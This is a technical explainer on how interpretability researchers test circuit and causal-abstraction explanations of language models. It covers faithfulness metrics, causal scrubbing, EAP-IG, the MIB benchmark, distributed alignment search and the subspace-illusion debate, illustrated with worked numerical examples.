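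A circuit C is minimal if, for every part *v* in C, there is a set K of other parts in C for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {*v*})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

Faithfulness here has a narrow meaning, that the circuit scores about as well as the model. To see why this isn't enough, suppose heads A and B can each supply a logit difference of 4 alone, and having both adds nothing. Someone finds A and proposes the circuit {A}:

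| Removed from both | Circuit {A} | Full model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Head A | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The circuit looks perfectly faithful, but it isn't complete, because the model still works without A and the circuit doesn't.

The circuit {A, B} is both complete and minimal. Removing A has no effect while B is present, but the minimality test allows us to remove B first, and removing A then lowers the score from 4 to 0. If we add an idle head D, the larger circuit isn't minimal, because removing D has no effect whichever other heads we remove first.

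Completeness is hard to check because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads (such as all the Name Mover Heads), and subsets built up one part at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The random subsets and whole classes produced small gaps, but the deliberate search produced gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. The heads in the subsets found by this search came from several classes and suggested no obvious missing mechanism.

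A simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full circuit. Tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads were enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but the deliberate search found similarly large gaps in both circuits. The full circuit is therefore the better explanation, but it still fails the deliberate search, which is the hardest test.

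In the minimality test, every part changed the score by at least 1 per cent of the full model's logit difference for some choice of K. This is a weak standard, especially because the researchers could choose a different K for each part.

An explanation should also predict behaviour on new kinds of prompts. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating the right name as well should make it err more often. Wang and colleagues put an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the introduction of the two names and the sentence in which John gives something away. The model rated the wrong name as more likely 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent on ordinary IOI sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the added length wasn't the cause. The prediction succeeded, though Wang and colleagues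 concede that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit. Their explanation also doesn't cover why some heads attended to the second "Mary".

### Self-repair

Redundancy like that of heads A and B occurs in real models. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Mover Heads, other heads made up for nearly all of the loss, an effect called self-repair. They used path patching on the ablated model to find the heads that now affected the logits directly, and added the eight strongest to the circuit as Backup Name Mover Heads. Before the ablation, four of these already behaved much like Name Mover Heads, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two favoured the subject. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, but they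 didn't test this.

Self-repair makes single ablations misleading. Suppose a head contributes 3 to the logit difference, and when we ablate it, later heads contribute 2.8 more than before. The logit difference falls by only 0.2, so the head seems unimportant even though it supplies most of that difference in a normal run. A search that ablates one head at a time may discard it. Path patching from the head directly to the logits would measure its contribution as 3, because the other heads' outputs are held fixed. A large direct effect with a small ablation effect is a sign of self-repair. Ablating heads in groups can then show which ones compensate.

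Whether to include a backup head in the explanation depends on whether the explanation is meant to cover only the intact model or also the model under intervention. If the head does nothing until another head is ablated, it plays no part in producing the normal output. But a circuit without it fails the completeness test, because that circuit can't predict what happens after the ablation.

### Causal scrubbing

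The three criteria test which parts belong to a circuit, but not the description of what each part computes. If we described a Name Mover Head as a verb detector, the circuit's scores would stay the same. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) presents a method that tests the description too. The researcher draws the model as a graph of computations, draws the explanation as a simpler graph, and matches each step of the explanation to a part of the model. The test then swaps activations that the explanation implies are interchangeable.

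Suppose a network receives three numbers and answers whether at least one of the first two is above 3. Our hypothesis is that part A represents whether the first number is above 3, part B represents whether the second is, and the output combines the two. A third part, C, doesn't matter, and neither does the third number. We test the hypothesis on the input (5, 2, 7), for which the right answer is yes:

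1. A should represent "yes". We randomly choose an input whose first number is also above 3, such as (8, 0, 4), and give A the 8. The other two numbers shouldn't matter to A, so we take them from another random input, (1, 9, 6). A runs on (8, 9, 6).
2. B should represent "no". We take the 1 from (6, 1, 2), whose second number is not above 3, and the other numbers from (4, 7, 3). B runs on (4, 1, 3).
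3. C shouldn't matter, so it runs on any random input, such as (0, 5, 8).
4. The network computes its output from these three activations, and we compare it with the right answer for (5, 2, 7).

We repeat this for many inputs and average the results. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before. If B also depends on the first number, the swaps will sometimes change what B passes on, and the network will make more mistakes.

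In an ordinary run, A, B and C all receive the same input. To give them different inputs, Redwood Research unfolds the network into a tree, in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. Without separate copies, replacing a number for A would also change it for B. But the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

The score is the proportion of the model's performance that survives the swaps:

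Performance recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

L is the loss, a measure of prediction error. L_model is the intact model's loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after the swaps, and L_shuffled is its loss when we randomly shuffle the correct answers. If these are 0, 0.28 and 1, the explanation recovers 72 per cent of the gap between L_shuffled and L_model.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The basic claim was that three heads pass the relevant information to the output. Two of them check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The score was 88 per cent when the explanation included details of how the first two heads work, 84 per cent with details of the third instead,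 and 72 per cent with both. A more specific explanation permits more swaps and so has more chances to fail. An explanation in which everything matters permits no swaps and scores 100 per cent, so a score means little unless we know how specific the explanation is.

The method also exposed gaps in the usual account of induction, in which one head records the previous token and another uses that record to predict a repeat. In a two-layer model without MLPs, on web text where induction was likely to help, this account recovered only 35 per cent of performance. Redwood Research then revised the account by letting the second head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, allowing more information from the first layer to reach it, and treating three first-layer heads separately. These changes raised the recovered performance to 86 per cent.

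Redwood Research lists several limits:

- **Exact matches:** Two activations count as interchangeable only if the explanation assigns them exactly the same value. If a part represents a continuous quantity, the method won't swap values that are merely close.
- **Available data:** If only one input in the dataset has a certain property, there is nothing to swap it with.
- **Correlated properties:** If two properties always occur together in the data, the method can't tell which one a part represents.

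A wrong explanation can also pass because its errors cancel. Suppose a model's logit difference is 4, with 4 coming from a mechanism we have named, and 2 and −2 from two others that we missed. Swapping removes the contributions of the two missed mechanisms, but these sum to zero, so the result still matches the intact model and the explanation appears complete.

Swapping can even improve the model. Suppose two parts each add the same random error, either +1 or −1, so that their sum is +2 or −2 and its variance is 4. If we resample the parts separately, their errors sometimes cancel and the variance falls to 2. An explanation that ignores the link between them may then score better than one that includes it. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add the details that change the explanation's score most. In the example with the logit difference of 4, an adversary could add the omitted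 mechanism that suppresses the answer, and the score would fall to 2.

A few months after publication, one of the method's authors commented that they no longer knew how to interpret the scores. They would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95 per cent, but couldn't say whether a lower score meant that an explanation was mostly right or nearly useless. In a later review, an author called the scoring method the most reasonable available, but said its poor results had helped persuade the team to abandon interpretability research. Another commenter replied that the method had supported explanations of several very small models, including one that does modular arithmetic.

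### Comparing a circuit with chance

Hypothesis tests offer a way to set a threshold. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed five. Each starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the researcher keeps unless the data contradict it:

| Test | Null hypothesis | The circuit passes if the data |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit and the full model beat each other about equally often | Don't contradict it |
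| Independence | Without the circuit, the model's score is unrelated to its original score | Don't contradict it |
| Minimality | Removing an edge of the circuit matters more than removing 90 per cent of irrelevant edges | Don't contradict it |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than at most 90 per cent of random circuits | Contradict it |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing at most 90 per cent of random circuits | Contradict it |

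Shi and colleagues estimated the effect of removing an irrelevant edge by adding random paths to the circuit and removing an edge from those paths. They assumed that these paths contribute nothing.

They tested six circuits. Two are in Tracr models, whose algorithms researchers already know. Researchers found the other four in trained transformers: the IOI circuit and a circuit for comparing years in GPT-2 small, and circuits for induction and Python documentation in much smaller models. On the year task, the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 41. The equivalence, independence and minimality tests gave these results:

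| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, proportion of x | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, reversing a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Comparing years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

In these three tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good, so a pass means only that there wasn't enough evidence to reject it. With too few prompts, a poor circuit could pass, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens. The equivalence test would also fail a circuit whose logit difference is always 0.01 below the model's, but could pass one with large errors in both directions.

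The circuits did better on the sufficiency test. They may be flawed, but they were much more faithful than an arbitrary set of parts. The IOI and year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model, and the other two trained-model circuits beat random circuits containing 30 per cent.

Removal was harder to interpret. Removing any of the four trained-model circuits did more damage than removing random parts from outside it. But when Shi and colleagues drew random circuits of the same size from the whole model, removing the Python documentation circuit did not do more damage than removing those. With resample ablation, removing the IOI or year circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model, which didn't happen with zero ablation. A large drop after removal is therefore weak evidence unless the researcher also tries other ablations.

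The two GPT-2 small circuits also contained unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the IOI circuit's edges and 50 per cent of the year circuit's without much loss of faithfulness. This matters because other researchers have treated both circuits as the correct answers when testing automatic search methods.

### Why overlap with a known circuit is not enough

Automatic search is necessary because even GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its heads, MLPs, input and output. One method, ACDC, removes edges one after another as long as the model's score stays within a set tolerance. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with a part's input, to estimate the effect of patching every edge at once. The score of an edge from *u* to *v* is:

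EAP score = (*z*′ᵤ − *z*ᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

Here *z*ᵤ is the output of *u* on the original prompt, *z*′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of *v*, measured on the original prompt.

This estimate fails when the loss is flat at the original prompt but changes further away. Suppose the loss is 2 − *z* when *z* is below 2 and 0 otherwise. If patching changes *z* from 4 to 0, the loss rises from 0 to 2. But the gradient at 4 is 0, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

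*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) therefore introduced EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several blends (usually five) of the corrupted and original prompts. If the blends in our example set *z* to 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4, the gradients are −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0. Multiplying their average, −0.4, by the change of −4 gives a score of 1.6, which is much closer to the true effect of 2.

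Hanna and colleagues compared the two methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. Both methods' circuits overlapped heavily with those earlier researchers had found by intervention, so a comparison based on overlap would have rated both highly. But EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful on four tasks. On a scale where 1 is the full model's score, they scored about 0.1 higher on the year task, at least 0.2 higher on matching capitals to countries, and higher by even more on verb agreement and on naming a word's category. On IOI, both methods levelled off at about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits from actual patching passed 0.8.

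A circuit can contain many of the right parts and still fail, as happened with verb agreement. EAP's circuits for this task were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had given too low a score to the edge from the input to the first MLP, which is essential for the task. Many of the heads in its circuits also had no incoming edges, so they received only corrupted information. After Hanna and colleagues removed such disconnected parts, nothing remained of the circuits with 100 and 200 edges. A circuit with 99 of the 100 edges in an answer key has 99 per cent overlap, but its faithfulness may be zero if the missing edge is the one that carries the input.

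The published circuit used as the answer key may also be wrong. *IBCircuit* (2026) still evaluates its method by overlap with published circuits. It reports that the method recovers the IOI circuit better than its rivals but does worse than ACDC on the year circuit, perhaps because the year task has many correct answers. The method may instead be leaving out parts that the model doesn't need, since Shi and colleagues found many unnecessary edges in the year circuit. A faithfulness test could distinguish between these explanations, which overlap can't do.

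EAP-IG is now a common choice, and the software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) recommends it as the default. EAP-IG circuits still need testing at the size a researcher intends to use. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares EAP-IG with ACDC on one task in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits kept 2 to 15 per cent of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size kept 79 to 99 per cent. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to find faithful circuits.

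### The MIB benchmark

Because scores depend so much on circuit size, *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares search methods across many sizes. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, though not every model is tested on every task. A separate track tests claims about where a model stores a particular variable.

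A method must supply circuits containing at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the model's edges. MIB replaces everything outside each circuit with activations from a corrupted prompt and computes faithfulness *f*, which is 0 when the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model and 1 when it matches the full model. It then combines the results into two scores, where *k* is the proportion of edges in the circuit:

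CPR = ∫ *f*(C_k) d*k*

CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(C_k)| d*k*

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher when circuits favour the right answer more strongly. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is lower when circuits behave more like the full model. If *f* is 1.5 for circuits up to half the model's size and 1 for larger ones, CPR is 1.25 and CMD is 0.25. If circuits of every size matched the model perfectly, CPR would fall to 1 and CMD to 0. CMD is therefore the better measure of whether a circuit explains the model, while CPR is suited to finding parts that help with the task.

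Here are some of the CMD scores that Mueller and colleagues report, all on a test that inserts activations from corrupted prompts:

| Search method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | Not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
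| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG had the best average score across the benchmark on both CMD and CPR. Methods that choose whole nodes did badly, partly because including a node means including all its outgoing edges. Patching each edge did poorly on Qwen, even though EAP and EAP-IG only estimate its results. Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for it because it was so slow. It also measures each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges together, as heads A and B illustrate.

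These scores barely reflect the faithfulness of small circuits. Half of the total comes from circuits with more than 50 per cent of the edges, and only about 1 per cent comes from circuits with less than 1 per cent. If a method's circuits failed completely with up to 2 per cent of the edges and were perfect with 5 per cent or more, its CMD would be about 0.03, the same as EAP-IG's score on IOI in GPT-2 small. Yet Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits with 1 to 2 per cent of the edges, because larger ones are harder to interpret. For anyone who wants a small circuit, faithfulness at that size is a more useful measure. MIB also never removes the circuit's own parts, so the incomplete circuit {A} would count as perfectly faithful.

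*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight new methods that three teams entered in a competition. One team averaged the scores of several search methods and raised CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43. Its CMD on the same task was 0.03. The two results can't come from the same circuits, because an average faithfulness of 2.43 would put CMD at 1.43 or more. Another team discarded edges that helped on some samples of prompts and hurt on others. Its CMD on IOI was 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Qwen, each 0.01 better than EAP-IG, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama it was 0.45, against EAP-IG's 0.14. Arad and colleagues see promise in both approaches, though neither team submitted results for every model and task.

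*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) used the benchmark to evaluate JUNTALEARNER, a search method that takes interactions between parts into account. Across 12 combinations of model and task, JUNTALEARNER's average CMD was about 0.24, compared with 0.92 for a rival method, MAttr. MAttr had the higher CPR, but mostly because its circuits favoured the right answer more strongly than the full model did.

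## Testing whether the model uses a particular variable

Some explanations identify both the parts of a network behind a behaviour and a quantity that those parts compute, such as the position of a repeated name in a sentence. Researchers test such a claim by changing the quantity inside the network and checking whether the output changes exactly as the explanation predicts.

### Causal abstraction

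Geiger and colleagues set out the theory behind this test in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) and propose it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The explanation has two parts. One is a simple causal model, meaning a short algorithm with named variables, and the other is a map that states which activations correspond to which variable. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if matching interventions give matching outputs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the requirement roughly like this:

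τ(State(network, *x*, ω(*i*))) ≈ State(algorithm, *x*, *i*)

Here *x* is an input and *i* is an intervention on the algorithm. The map ω translates *i* into a change to the network's activations, and τ translates the resulting activations back into values of the algorithm's variables. In practice, most researchers compare only the final outputs.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a* + *b* + *c*. Our hypothesis is that it first computes S = *a* + *b*, holds S in the activation at a certain location, and then adds *c*. We can test this with two inputs:

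1. Run the network on the base input (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on the source input (4, 5, 6) and record the activation at the location.
3. Run it on the base input again, but replace the activation at the location with the recorded one.

In the algorithm, S becomes 4 + 5 = 9 while *c* stays at 3, so the network should output 12. This procedure, called an interchange intervention, is activation patching with a more precise prediction, because the output must change to a particular value.

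Even so, an output of 12 doesn't settle the matter. If the location held *b* + *c* instead, and later layers added *a*, the swap would give 11 + 1, which is also 12. A second source input separates the two hypotheses:

| What the location holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 12 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 15 |
| *a* only | 9 | 9 |
| The complete sum | 15 | 18 |
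| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Researchers therefore repeat the swap on many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's.

The choice of pairs affects the IIA. With the source (0, 3, 6), S is 3 in both inputs, so the algorithm predicts no change, and even a location that the network ignores passes the test. A dataset with many such pairs would give useless locations a high IIA. On a balanced yes-or-no task, guessing gives an IIA of about 50 per cent.

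The result also depends on which interventions are tried. Asiaee considers tests that swap each of an algorithm's variables with some probability *p*. With ten variables, a test swaps one on average when *p* is 0.1 and five when *p* is 0.5, which is much harsher. An IIA of 100 per cent therefore shows that the algorithm predicts the network's behaviour under the interventions tried, on inputs like those tested. Other interventions may still expose a difference.

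A single average also doesn't show which inputs an explanation holds for. Suppose the network follows our algorithm on half of all inputs, and a swap works only if both inputs belong to that half. Random pairs would then give an IIA of 25 per cent, although the explanation is perfect for half the inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) presents a method for finding such groups. The method sorts inputs by whether their activations are interchangeable, then trains a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

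### Learning which directions to swap

So far we have assumed that each variable has its own location. But a network may spread one variable over many neurons, and each of those neurons may carry several variables. Suppose another network computes (*a* + *b*) × *c*, and two of its neurons hold S + *c* and S − *c*, where S = *a* + *b*. Later layers recover S and *c* from these and multiply them. On the base input (1, 2, 3) the neurons hold (6, 0), and on the source input (4, 5, 6) they hold (15, 3). Replacing the base input's S with the source input's should give 9 × 3 = 27, but swapping only the first neuron gives 56.25 and swapping only the second gives 6.75.

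The swap works if we exchange a direction instead of a neuron. Let **v** be a direction of length 1, and let **h** stand for an activation:

**h**_new = **h**_base + (**v** · **h**_source − **v** · **h**_base) **v**

This formula replaces the base activation's component along **v** with the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to **v** unchanged. With **v** = (1, 1)/√2, the new activation is (6, 0) + (6, 6) = (12, 6). Later layers recover S = 9 and *c* = 3 from this activation, and the output is 27.

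Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions automatically. Geiger and colleagues introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The researcher chooses a layer, a variable and a number of directions *k*. DAS starts with *k* arbitrary perpendicular directions, swaps the activation's components along them between pairs of inputs, and compares the network's output with the algorithm's. Gradient descent then adjusts the directions to make the network more likely to give the algorithm's answer, while the network's weights stay fixed. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies a later version, Boundless DAS, to the language model Alpaca. Boundless DAS also learns how many directions to swap.

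In the original experiments, DAS found perfect alignments for two variables: whether two things are equal, and whether one word entails another, as "poodle" entails "dog". But the entailment representation broke down into representations of the individual words. Copying both words into another run also copies the relation between them, so the swap worked even though the directions encoded the words rather than the entailment variable in the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues could not break down the equality representation in this way. They recommend checking whether a representation has simpler parts even when the alignment is perfect.

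### The subspace illusion

DAS searches for any direction that produces the right outputs, so it may find one that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. It can occur with only two neurons.

Suppose the rest of the network reads only the second neuron. The base activation is (−1, 0) and the source activation is (1, 0). The first neuron distinguishes the two inputs but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is 0 on every normal input. If we patch along **v** = (1, 1)/√2, the calculation is:

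**v** · **h**_source − **v** · **h**_base = 1/√2 − (−1/√2) = √2

**h**_new = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second neuron is now 1, so the output changes. But if we replace the whole activation with the source's, we get (1, 0). The second neuron is still 0, and the output stays the same. So the change in output in the first case doesn't show that **v** carries the information that distinguishes the inputs and that the network uses it.

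The direction **v** combines a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but has no effect, with a dormant direction, which has an effect but doesn't vary. The patch reads the difference between the inputs along the disconnected direction and writes it into the dormant one, which activates a hidden pathway of the kind Grant and colleagues describe.

Transformer MLP layers have many dimensions where this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 numbers and multiplies them by a matrix that reduces them to 768. At least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space, three quarters of the total, therefore have no effect on later computation.

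### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed, some heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) signal to the Name Mover Heads whether the repeated name came first or second. If we run the model on "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" but replace this signal with the one from a sentence that begins "Then, John and Mary", the model should answer "John".

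The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. They tested both directions on names, objects, places and a sentence template that they had not used in training. Their main measure was the proportion of the logit difference that a swap removes. For example, a swap that reduces the difference from 3.5 to 1.75 removes 50 per cent. If a swap removes more than 100 per cent, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

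| What the researchers swapped | Logit difference removed | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that the MLP's output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the Name Mover Heads' queries read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream at that position | 123.6% | 54.8% |

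The MLP direction behaved like (1, 1)/√2 in the example. It lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and swapping the whole activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in both tests. It also closely resembled the direction to which the Name Mover Heads' attention is most sensitive, which Makelov and colleagues had computed without DAS. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, while random directions in the residual stream would have a similarity of about 0.03.

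In another test, they gave a copy of the MLP random weights, trained a direction on its activations, and added the effect of each swap to the real MLP's output. This direction reduced the logit difference more than the original direction did. Since a random MLP has learned nothing about names, this kind of effect can't show that the real MLP has learned something about them.

They found the same pattern with facts in GPT-2 XL. For pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", DAS found a direction in an MLP where swapping the activation changed the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and swapping the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

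This is relevant to the editing method ROME, which changes a stored fact through a simple change to an MLP's output matrix. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits with interventions on a single direction, and those interventions failed almost completely without their disconnected part. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the edited layer originally stored the fact. Earlier researchers had noticed that ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

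Makelov and colleagues expect the illusion to be common. If one part of a network sends a signal to another through the residual stream, every MLP in between also receives the signal, and the MLP's hidden activation will usually vary with it. The MLP can also write to the direction that the receiving part reads. Together, these two conditions can produce the illusion even if the MLP plays no role in the task.

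They acknowledge that the MLP may instead contain two directions that both carry the signal but whose effects cancel out, and that the patch may disturb only one of them. They consider this unlikely because the illusion also appears with random weights, and because it would be odd if strong signals cancelled almost exactly in every MLP between two communicating heads. These reasons make cancellation less plausible, but none of their experiments rules it out.

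### The dispute over the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They see these directions as facts about how networks represent information, which a good method should be able to find.

Their main argument uses a small network built by Makelov and colleagues. It turns an input *x* into three hidden numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals *x*. The third number therefore carries the input to the output. If we run the network on 1 and swap in the third number from a run on 5, it outputs 5. Wu and colleagues then apply the check from the GPT-2 experiments, removing the part of the third number's direction that doesn't affect the output. The swap now raises the output only to 1.8, which is 20 per cent of its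 original effect, so the direction fails the check even though both sides consider it sound.

The 20 per cent, however, depends on whether we rescale the direction after removing part of it. The removal shortens the direction, and the patching formula assumes a length of 1. If we rescale the remaining part to length 1, the output is 5 again and the sound direction passes, but so does the suspicious direction in this network, (1, 1, 0)/√2. Without rescaling, the suspicious direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, more than the sound direction does. The check fails to separate the two either way, because only one direction affects the output and any part left after the removal must lie along it. In GPT-2's MLPs, many directions can affect the output, so the check can be more informative there.

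Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the distinction is artificial in this network. If we rotate the axes used to describe the hidden activations, the suspicious direction becomes the one that carries the input. They argue that GPT-2 is different because the rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, and these are separate parts of the model. This argument depends on heads and MLPs being natural units for an explanation.

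Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. They regard an IIA of about 4 per cent as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 small gets about 92 per cent of these sentences right. The logit measure can also make a trivial change look large. If the right and wrong names share all the probability, a swap that lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 about halves the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several parts usually contribute to a signal. If swapping one part removes half the logit difference, swapping three such parts together would change the answer.

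The objection to the factual experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce the source's answer, so it matches an algorithm that returns that answer whatever the question. The direction probably wouldn't work on other facts.

The two groups agree on much of the evidence, and the later conference version of the illusion paper lists Geiger as a co-author. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on the IOI task themselves, IIA was 70 per cent in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 per cent in that layer's MLP. They traced most of the signal to the layer's attention heads. IIA was about 11 per cent in the residual stream before the layer, 48 per cent in the combined output of its heads and 69 per cent after the layer. No single head scored above 0, and the two heads Wang and colleagues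 had emphasised scored less than 20 per cent together, so the signal seems to be spread over many heads.

The dispute suggests several checks for anyone who has found a direction with DAS:

- **Swap the whole activation.** Use pairs of inputs that differ only in the variable, such as (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 3) for S in the addition network. If the direction changes the output but the whole activation doesn't, the direction may depend on a dormant pathway.
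- **Remove what later layers can't read.** Restore the remaining direction to length 1 and repeat the swap. A large loss of effect is a warning sign.
- **Report IIA as well as the logit difference.** The first shows whether answers change, and the second can detect a partial contribution.
- **Search the residual stream first.** At a given token position, every earlier part's contribution passes through it, so a signal can't bypass the patch there as it can bypass an MLP.

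Removing the unread part is harder in the residual stream, because the later heads together read every direction in it. Makelov and colleagues considered only the three Name Mover Heads, whose queries read 192 of the 768 dimensions. They could choose these heads because Wang and colleagues had already mapped the circuit, but researchers studying a new task may not know which later parts matter.

### Flexible maps can fit almost any algorithm

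DAS combines neurons linearly, but causal abstraction doesn't require this. The map may be any reversible function, so a researcher could transform the activation in a complicated way, swap some of the resulting numbers, and transform it back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the map, the test becomes almost meaningless. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that performs the task, provided that:

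- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are
- no two inputs produce the same activation in any layer
- every layer has, for each possible output, some activation that leads to it
- the network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps

Our addition network shows roughly why. Suppose it actually computes *b* + *c* first and never computes *a* + *b*. Each input has its own activation, so a flexible map can assign S = 3, *c* = 3 to the activation for (1, 2, 3) and S = 9, *c* = 6 to the activation for (4, 5, 6). After the swap, the labels are S = 9 and *c* = 3. The reverse map then only has to turn these labels into some activation that makes the network output 12. The test succeeds, but the map did the addition that we attributed to the network.

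The proof shows only that such a map exists. To find out whether training can find one, Sutter and colleagues compared linear maps with reversible neural networks. In their first task, a small network receives four items and must decide whether the first two match each other if and only if the last two do. The natural algorithm computes the two comparisons and then compares the results. With linear maps, IIA for this algorithm dropped sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the two comparisons are no longer available there as separate variables. With the non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it could not be used to locate the comparisons in the network. Even in a network with random, untrained weights, IIA with the most complex map was more than 80 per cent.

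They also tested the IOI task in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The non-linear map reached an IIA of 100 per cent in untrained models of every size. For the two smallest models, which never learn the task, IIA was lower after training than before. The largest model began to solve the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100 per cent at every stage, including before training. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task.

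These untrained models can't perform the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Their result is more worrying because the map and the swap together solved a problem that the models couldn't.

### Restricting the map and testing it elsewhere

One response is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues consider this reasonable when there is independent evidence that the network encodes the variable linearly. But researchers often use the same test to find out how the network encodes the variable, in which case allowing only linear maps assumes part of the answer. The problem also occurs with linear maps. In these experiments they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, and in earlier studies similar methods scored above chance on random models.

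A stricter option is to avoid learning a map. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) presents a way to simplify a network by keeping some of its activations and replacing the rest. Each variable in the simplified network is one of the original activations, so a swap copies that activation. This prevents the map from doing the computation, but the method can miss a variable that the network spreads across many neurons, which is the problem DAS was meant to solve.

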